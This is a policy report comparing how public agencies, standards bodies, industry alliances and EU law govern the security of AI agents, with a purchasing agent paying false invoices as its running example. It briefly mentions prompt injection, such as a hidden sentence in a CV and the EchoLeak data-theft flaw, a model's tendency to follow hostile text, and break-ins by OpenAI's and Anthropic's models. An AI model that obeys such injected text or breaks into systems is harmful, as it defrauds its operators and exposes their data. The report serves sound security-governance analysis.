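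NIST's other texts only partly fill the gap. The practices it wrote with the NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. NIST intends its draft taxonomy of attacks as a common language for later standards and practice guides. The six-agency guidance has more official advice for a company running a purchasing agent.

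### Singapore's addendum

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency consulted the public at a later stage of drafting. It published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, then released a draft addendum on agents in October 2025 and accepted comments until the end of the year. The engineer could have proposed an exact sentence for a specific place in the draft, whereas CAISI only asked questions.

Reviewers can spot a missing control or an unworkable rule more easily when they have a draft to comment on. But they also tend to correct the draft rather than ask whether the document should take another form. Singapore added to existing guidelines, which is roughly what most respondents later asked NIST to do.

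*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper on a Singapore government website, describes "epistemic overload", in which organisations face so many recommendations that they struggle to tell which ones apply to them. Further guidance could make this problem worse. Many frameworks are also too general to translate into steps for a particular application. The engineer's rule, by contrast, is specific enough that a developer could implement it the same day.

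The paper also describes how responsibility is divided. One company may train the model, another may provide the software for building agents, and a third may decide what data and permissions the agent gets. None of them can guarantee the security of the whole system. A survey for the paper found that many organisations first give agents read-only access, then add narrow rights to make changes once the agents prove reliable. The purchasing agent could start by matching invoices to contracts and later be allowed to pay small invoices.

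### How ETSI, ISO and the IETF approve texts

Formal standards bodies all aim for consensus, but they measure it differently.

Companies, public bodies and universities join the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and send people to its technical committees. A committee can approve a technical specification itself, but a European Standard needs a vote by national standards bodies, which first hold a public enquiry. Larger countries' votes count for more, and the standard passes with at least 71% of the weighted votes. An engineer can join a committee through an employer that belongs to ETSI, or comment through her national standards body during the enquiry.

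A standards body can work fairly quickly when a government supplies a text to start from, as ETSI did with its baseline security requirements for AI. The UK published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025. ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that April and a European Standard about nine months later. The requirements cover AI systems in general, but one suits agents well. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. Under this requirement, the purchasing agent could not be given permission to change contracts.

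ISO works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on information technology. Their members are national standards bodies, and one joint committee handles AI and another handles information security. Experts write a working draft, and the committee revises it until it is ready for an international ballot. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. ISO usually plans for a project to take 18 to 36 months.

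The engineer would have to persuade her country's committee, which would then have to persuade the others. This gives small countries a say and makes it hard for one company to control the result, although its employees can sit on several national committees. The process is also slow compared with how quickly companies adopt agents. ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025, when companies were already connecting agents to their email and databases.

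The best-known ISO/IEC standard for AI, 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Independent auditors can certify that a company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its systems, but this does not show that the company's AI purchasing agent would reject a false invoice.

Anyone can post a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and join its mailing lists. The IETF has no members, and people take part as individuals. If a working group adopts a draft, its chairs look for "rough consensus" instead of holding a formal vote. The group must deal with every serious objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction, so one person who finds a real flaw can matter more than 20 who like the text. After a last call for comments from the whole IETF, a steering group reviews the draft and decides whether to publish it as a standard.

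The IETF's main work on agent security concerns identity and access. The framework by Kasselman and colleagues is now a working group draft, still near the start of the standards process. The engineer's rule about account numbers would not belong in an IETF standard, because the IETF specifies how systems communicate, not how a company should pay its bills.

### Which texts have legal force

The guidance from the six agencies and Singapore is voluntary, as are the formal standards. NIST's catalogue of controls is a partial exception, because US information security law requires federal agencies to use it. An overlay for agents could therefore affect government vendors first.

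Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to expect stricter compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduce risk. The law firm points to US government procurement, the EU AI Act and a new Chinese policy on agents. Keeping good records takes little effort compared with reconstructing a decision after an incident, though law firms earn money from such preparations.

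Two EU laws already set binding requirements. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements, including software that a vendor sells for use on a customer's computers. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to file a fuller notification within 72 hours, as Constantin reports. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The rest of the law, including its security requirements for products, applies from 11 December 2027.

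Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor sells its software in the EU and learns at 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 March 2027 that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. The vendor must send the first warning by 10 a.m. on Friday and the fuller notification by 10 a.m. on Sunday. Under the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft, a first confidential report would not be due until the following Wednesday.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the product but not how a customer uses it. If the manufacturing company gives a sound product permission to change contracts and an attacker exploits that permission, the vendor may have nothing to report. Prompt injection is harder to classify. A specific path for stealing data can clearly count as a vulnerability, since EchoLeak received an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. It is less clear whether a model's general tendency to follow hostile text counts as one.

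The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that companies use to select job applicants. An agent that ranks CVs is in this category, but one that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't. The maker of a high-risk system must enable human oversight, build in automatic logging and achieve an appropriate level of cyber security. The security requirement includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which could cover a hidden sentence in a CV, but the Act doesn't prescribe a particular defence.

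These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents.

Standards can acquire legal effect through both laws. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's official journal for this purpose, regulators presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. A European Standard gets this status only if it is listed. Makers may use another method, but they must show that it meets the requirements. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their delays were one reason the Commission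 proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

### The procedures compared

The table includes EU legislation to show what a binding rule requires. The times are not strictly comparable, because some groups start from an existing text and others from scratch.

| Procedure | Time to publication | Who votes | Openness of drafts | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Drafting time undisclosed | No public vote; the agencies agree among themselves | CISA's survey opened at publication | Voluntary |
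| NIST | Four months from the request to a summary of comments; no draft agent overlay after 14 months | Nobody; NIST decides | Public drafts, with weeks for comments | Voluntary for companies; federal agencies must use the control catalogue |
| Singapore's addendum | More than two months for comments on the draft | Nobody; the agency decides | Public draft | Voluntary |
| ETSI | About a year from the UK's code to a European Standard | Members on specifications; national bodies on European Standards | Public enquiry for European Standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it |
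| ISO/IEC | Usually 18 to 36 months | National standards bodies, with one vote each | National bodies collect comments; finished texts usually cost money | Voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it |
| IETF | Often several years | No formal votes; chairs judge rough consensus | All drafts are public and free | Voluntary, but products may need it to connect |
| Consortia (OWASP and CoSAI) | Ten months from OWASP's taxonomy to its Top 10; a year from CoSAI's launch to its principles | OWASP's project leaders and board; CoSAI's steering committee | Anyone can contribute to drafts | Voluntary unless a contract relies on it |
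| EU legislation (Cyber Resilience Act) | More than two years from proposal to entry into force, then three more until it fully applies | The European Parliament and national governments | Public proposal and amendments | Binding, with fines |

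## Whether industry alliances should write the rules

Few companies that use agents face a binding rule on how to secure them, so it matters who writes the voluntary advice. The case for leaving this to industry runs as follows:

1. The companies that build and run agents know the most about how agents fail.
2. Voluntary groups publish faster than governments.
3. Companies adopt rules that they helped to write.
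4. Industry should therefore draft the rules.

### What companies know

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models largely support the claim about knowledge, because the developers held the transcripts that explained them.

Companies that buy agents have useful knowledge too. *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) describes a toolkit that more than 30 chief information security officers met weekly to write. At the manufacturing company, the finance staff know how often suppliers change banks, and therefore how many genuine invoices a strict payment rule would delay. A group of mostly vendors could overlook these delays.

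Drafters therefore need what companies know, but companies don't have to do the drafting. A government can invite engineers to comment or require developers to hand over incident records. Requiring records can reveal failures that a developer could choose not to mention if it drafted the rules itself.

### What speed is worth

CoSAI lists six publications between September 2025 and May 2026, on subjects from signing model files to agents' identities. NIST published no draft overlay for agents in that period. But governments aren't always slow. The six agencies published their guidance less than five months after OWASP's Top 10 for agents.

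Speed matters most for advice that goes out of date quickly, such as lists of new attacks or settings for a particular protocol. CoSAI's paper on MCP, for example, needed revision within about six months. A slower body could, without much loss, write rules that don't depend on a protocol's version, such as the rule that text in a stranger's email must never determine who gets paid.

### How many organisations apply the advice

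Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many organisations lack basic controls for agents. The most detailed, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), is a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Only 22% said their organisation applied its access rules to agents very consistently. Shared accounts for agents were used by 43%, while 36% gave agents their own identities and 31% let them act under a person's identity. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) Human approval for sensitive actions was more common, at 53%.

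Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It benefits if readers conclude that companies lack identity controls. The respondents had less reason to exaggerate, since they were describing weaknesses in their own organisations, but they probably weren't a random sample.

Other surveys measure different things and give similarly low figures. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that 12% of respondents had a documented and regularly tested way to shut down or override AI systems. More than half didn't know how long it would take to halt one. In a survey by the security company Check Point, reported by TechInformed, 17% of organisations had broadly deployed controls such as input validation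 and tool authorisation.

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) has a representative sample but covers AI in general. In it, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security practices for it. The interviews took place between August and December 2025, before most of the guidance on agents appeared.

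Low expected losses may explain these low figures better than ignorance does. A business that expects a breach to cost it nothing has little reason to study a guideline, whoever wrote it. In the same survey, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and 95% of businesses put it at £4,000 or less.

None of these surveys compares companies that helped write guidance with companies that didn't, so they don't directly test whether taking part leads companies to adopt it. Research on the chemical industry comes closer. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, US chemical companies created a voluntary code called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and, like OWASP's and CoSAI's guidance,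 no real penalties, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership without following the code.

### The case for public bodies

The opposing argument starts from the incentives of the people who draft:

1. Members of industry groups sell the products that the guidance recommends.
2. Companies outside a group owe it nothing.
3. Nobody checks whether members follow the advice.
4. Public bodies should therefore lead.

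Vendors that help write security guidelines have a conflict of interest. Suppose a guideline leads 10,000 companies to each spend $500 a year on one vendor's identity product. The vendor gains $5 million a year in sales and can pay an engineer to attend every meeting. No single buyer would save enough to justify sending someone to object. At CoSAI, sponsors also control which work is approved. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* gives each sponsor one voting representative on the board that approves official work, while the technical committee has one representative in total.

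A recommendation can be sound even if its author profits from it. ASD and its partners, which sell nothing, also tell organisations to give each agent its own identity. The conflict of interest matters more when ASD and its partners don't back a recommendation, for example if an industry group recommended one brand of sandbox.

George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, used the same reasoning about concentrated gains to explain why industries often come to control the agencies that regulate them, which economists call regulatory capture. Regulatory capture weakens the case for having public bodies write the rules, because an agency that depends on vendors' comments can also adopt their preferences. But an agency at least has a legal duty to the public, and courts and legislators can question its decisions.

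OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, had no obligations to it, but its members had not promised much either. In *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026), John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, warns that many new initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. Such standards would be harmful if they persuaded legislators to wait and companies then ignored them.

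Businesses don't always follow security guidance just because a government wrote it. Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies five basic kinds of security control. DSIT found that 24% of businesses reported having all five, but only 5% held the certificate, compared with 35% of large businesses. Governments write both enforced and unenforced advice, so it is more useful to distinguish guidance by whether anyone enforces it than by who wrote it.

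### Open drafts, neutral hosts and official citation

Defenders of industry groups reply that anyone can read and correct the groups' drafts. The Linux Foundation, for example, invited contributions to the SAFE draft in a public repository. This helps outsiders catch errors, but they need time and early notice to contribute. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that influence over international standards depends heavily on hearing about proposals early and presenting a united position. A vendor with a full-time standards team is better able to do both than the manufacturer's security engineer.

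Open membership can even make capture easier. In 1980, the US National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, in its model electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. Many states and cities routinely wrote the code into law, so the steel makers in effect kept plastic conduit out of buildings. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying.

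Moving a project to a neutral host, as the Open Secure AI Alliance did, doesn't settle who gets a vote.

An official citation can show that someone with no product to sell has examined a text, but how much it shows depends on who examined it. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to AI security, says it shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, also co-edits that EU standard. His experience is useful to both projects, but agreement between them is weak evidence, as is agreement between OWASP and CoSAI.

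### How payment card rules gained force

The payment card industry shows how private rules can become almost compulsory. In the early 2000s, card companies ran separate security programmes for merchants. In December 2004 they combined their requirements into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which includes rules on encryption, access and logging. In 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council to maintain it.

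Each card company requires banks to make their merchants comply, and the banks put that requirement in their contracts with merchants. A merchant that refuses can lose the ability to take cards, though the council itself doesn't punish anyone.

Many merchants still didn't comply until Visa used financial incentives and fines. In December 2006, it offered banks $20 million and threatened monthly fines of up to $25,000 for each large merchant that hadn't shown compliance. Visa reported that compliance among the largest US merchants rose from about one in eight in 2006 to more than three-quarters by the end of 2007. In 2009, Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the standard.

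The effect on security is harder to measure than the effect on compliance. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, passed an assessment in 2008. The following January, it announced a breach that began with SQL injection and exposed about 130 million card numbers. Target passed an assessment in September 2013, weeks before thieves used a contractor's credentials to enter its network and steal about 40 million card numbers. After the Heartland breach, Visa maintained that no breached company had been compliant when it was breached. But if investigators always find a lapse afterwards, no breach can count as evidence against the standard, and customers learn little from a certificate.

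Compliance also faded between assessments. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that 55.4% of organisations fully complied at interim reviews in 2016 but only 27.9% did in 2019. The standard may well have prevented many thefts, but researchers lack a good comparison group because nearly every merchant was subject to it.

No organisation has the position in the market for agents that Visa has in card payments. A company can run a purchasing agent without the approval of any alliance. Cloud providers, insurers or card companies could impose conditions, but each would control only part of the market.

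### Duplicate work and MOSAIC

Companies have been founding groups faster than the groups can divide up the work. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counts at least five industry initiatives to repair open-source software announced between May and July 2026, three of which involved the Linux Foundation or one of its branches. Maintainers did need help. The team behind the encryption software OpenSSL, for example, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. But maintainers who are short of time now also have to work out which initiative to ask.

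Overlapping guidance helps when one group's document covers a threat that another's omits. But the documents use terms inconsistently, and a security team may have to answer several questionnaires about the same control.

Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC) is an attempt to reduce these problems without merging the groups. According to MOSAIC's website, it began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only meeting in the Washington area, which the OWASP AI Exchange led and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, co-hosted. It has eight founding participants:

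- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning
- the Center for Internet Security
- the Cloud Security Alliance
- CoSAI
- NIST
- the OWASP AI Exchange
- the OWASP GenAI Security Project
- the SANS Institute.

NIST is the only government body on the list. The list doesn't include ASD, ISO, ETSI, the IETF or the Open Secure AI Alliance, which didn't yet exist.

Participants remain independent, so MOSAIC can't make OWASP or CoSAI change a document. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* lists shared definitions, a common template for describing each initiative, and agents' identity as the first joint topic, with NIST as convenor. It set a target date of 1 August 2026 for a charter that the organisations themselves would accept. Until then, MOSAIC depended on the personal commitments of the people who had attended.

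Participants have described MOSAIC in different ways. In *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), the Center for Internet Security promises working groups and published best practices. Van der Veer's message to OWASP's board, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026), calls it a "lightweight" platform and not a new entity. At worst, he expects a map of existing initiatives and a few issues to settle. Although MOSAIC is meant to reduce duplication, he also asked the board to speed up approval because he didn't want another participant to set up a rival repository first.

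The evidence that guidance overlaps is stronger than the evidence that the overlap causes breaches. The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) argues that conflicting definitions lead to real incidents, citing a survey in which 27% of organisations linked breaches to gaps in their teams' skills. SANS sells training to fill such gaps, which could have many causes besides conflicting definitions.

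### When cooperation becomes an antitrust risk

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. US courts hold some, such as price-fixing, illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, and that the agreement would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied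 that the work didn't need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, which most guidance on agents doesn't limit. The legal risk depends on what competitors agree to do. If several vendors of purchasing agents publish advice to check account numbers against contracts, the risk is low because each can still compete on price and features. The risk would be much higher if they agreed not to sell a payment tool before 2028, or wrote a requirement that only their own sandboxes could meet. Such a requirement would resemble the vote against plastic conduit.

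The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) contains antitrust experts' answers to a question about competitors that jointly slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standards organisation could address safety within existing law, and a third preferred regulation in advance, saying developers' incentives had proved inadequate.

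One expert also doubted that courts may allow a restriction on competition because it improves safety, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that banning competitive bids protected the public from dangerous work. A group that defends a restriction on safety grounds alone could therefore lose even if the danger is real.

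Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, want Congress to pass a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For ordinary security guidance, Miller's view fits the experts' answers well. An alliance would remove much of the antitrust risk by publishing its drafts, not discussing prices or release dates, and setting requirements that any vendor can meet.

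### Public adoption, certification and liability

Industry and government can also share the work. The table compares three ways to do this, using the example of a rule that the purchasing agent may pay only accounts in the contract record.

| Arrangement | How it would support the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry drafts, a public body adopts | A regulator or government buyer makes the rule a requirement | The public body may copy wording that favours certain vendors |
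| Independent certification | An assessor sends the agent invoices with false account numbers | The result may not hold after the vendor adds a tool |
| Liability | The party that failed to install the check pays for the loss | Courts are slow, and the cause may be hard to prove |

Since 1996, US law has generally required federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own. Under federal policy, these bodies are supposed to balance different interests, which an alliance with a board made up almost entirely of sponsors might struggle to show. An agency could still use companies' knowledge without giving them the final decision. It could take a single good requirement from an industry text, ask buyers and independent researchers to test it, and adopt a specific, dated version.

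Braidwood (2026), in *The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026*, describes an AI certification scheme from October 2025, run by the Cloud Security Alliance, with two levels, a self-assessment and an audit. The alliance's catalogue has 243 controls. A self-assessment costs less but has the weakness King and Lenox identified in Responsible Care. An audit is more credible, but a passed assessment can quickly become misleading, as it did at Heartland and Target. Agents change even faster than card systems, so a certificate should name the tools, permissions and model the assessor tested, and should lapse when the vendor changes any of them.

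Liability rules leave companies free to choose their controls but make someone pay when the controls fail. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told Muncaster that the industry needs agreed rules on liability for agents that exceed their scope. Payment cards again offer a precedent. In October 2015, US card networks began charging certain counterfeit fraud losses to the merchant or card issuer that hadn't adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at merchants with chip readers, although some criminals switched to online fraud.

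A similar rule for purchasing agents could make the vendor pay for a $6,200 false invoice if its product offered no account check, or make the manufacturing company pay if it had switched the check off. It would work only if the logs showed who was responsible and a small vendor had enough money or insurance to cover the claims.
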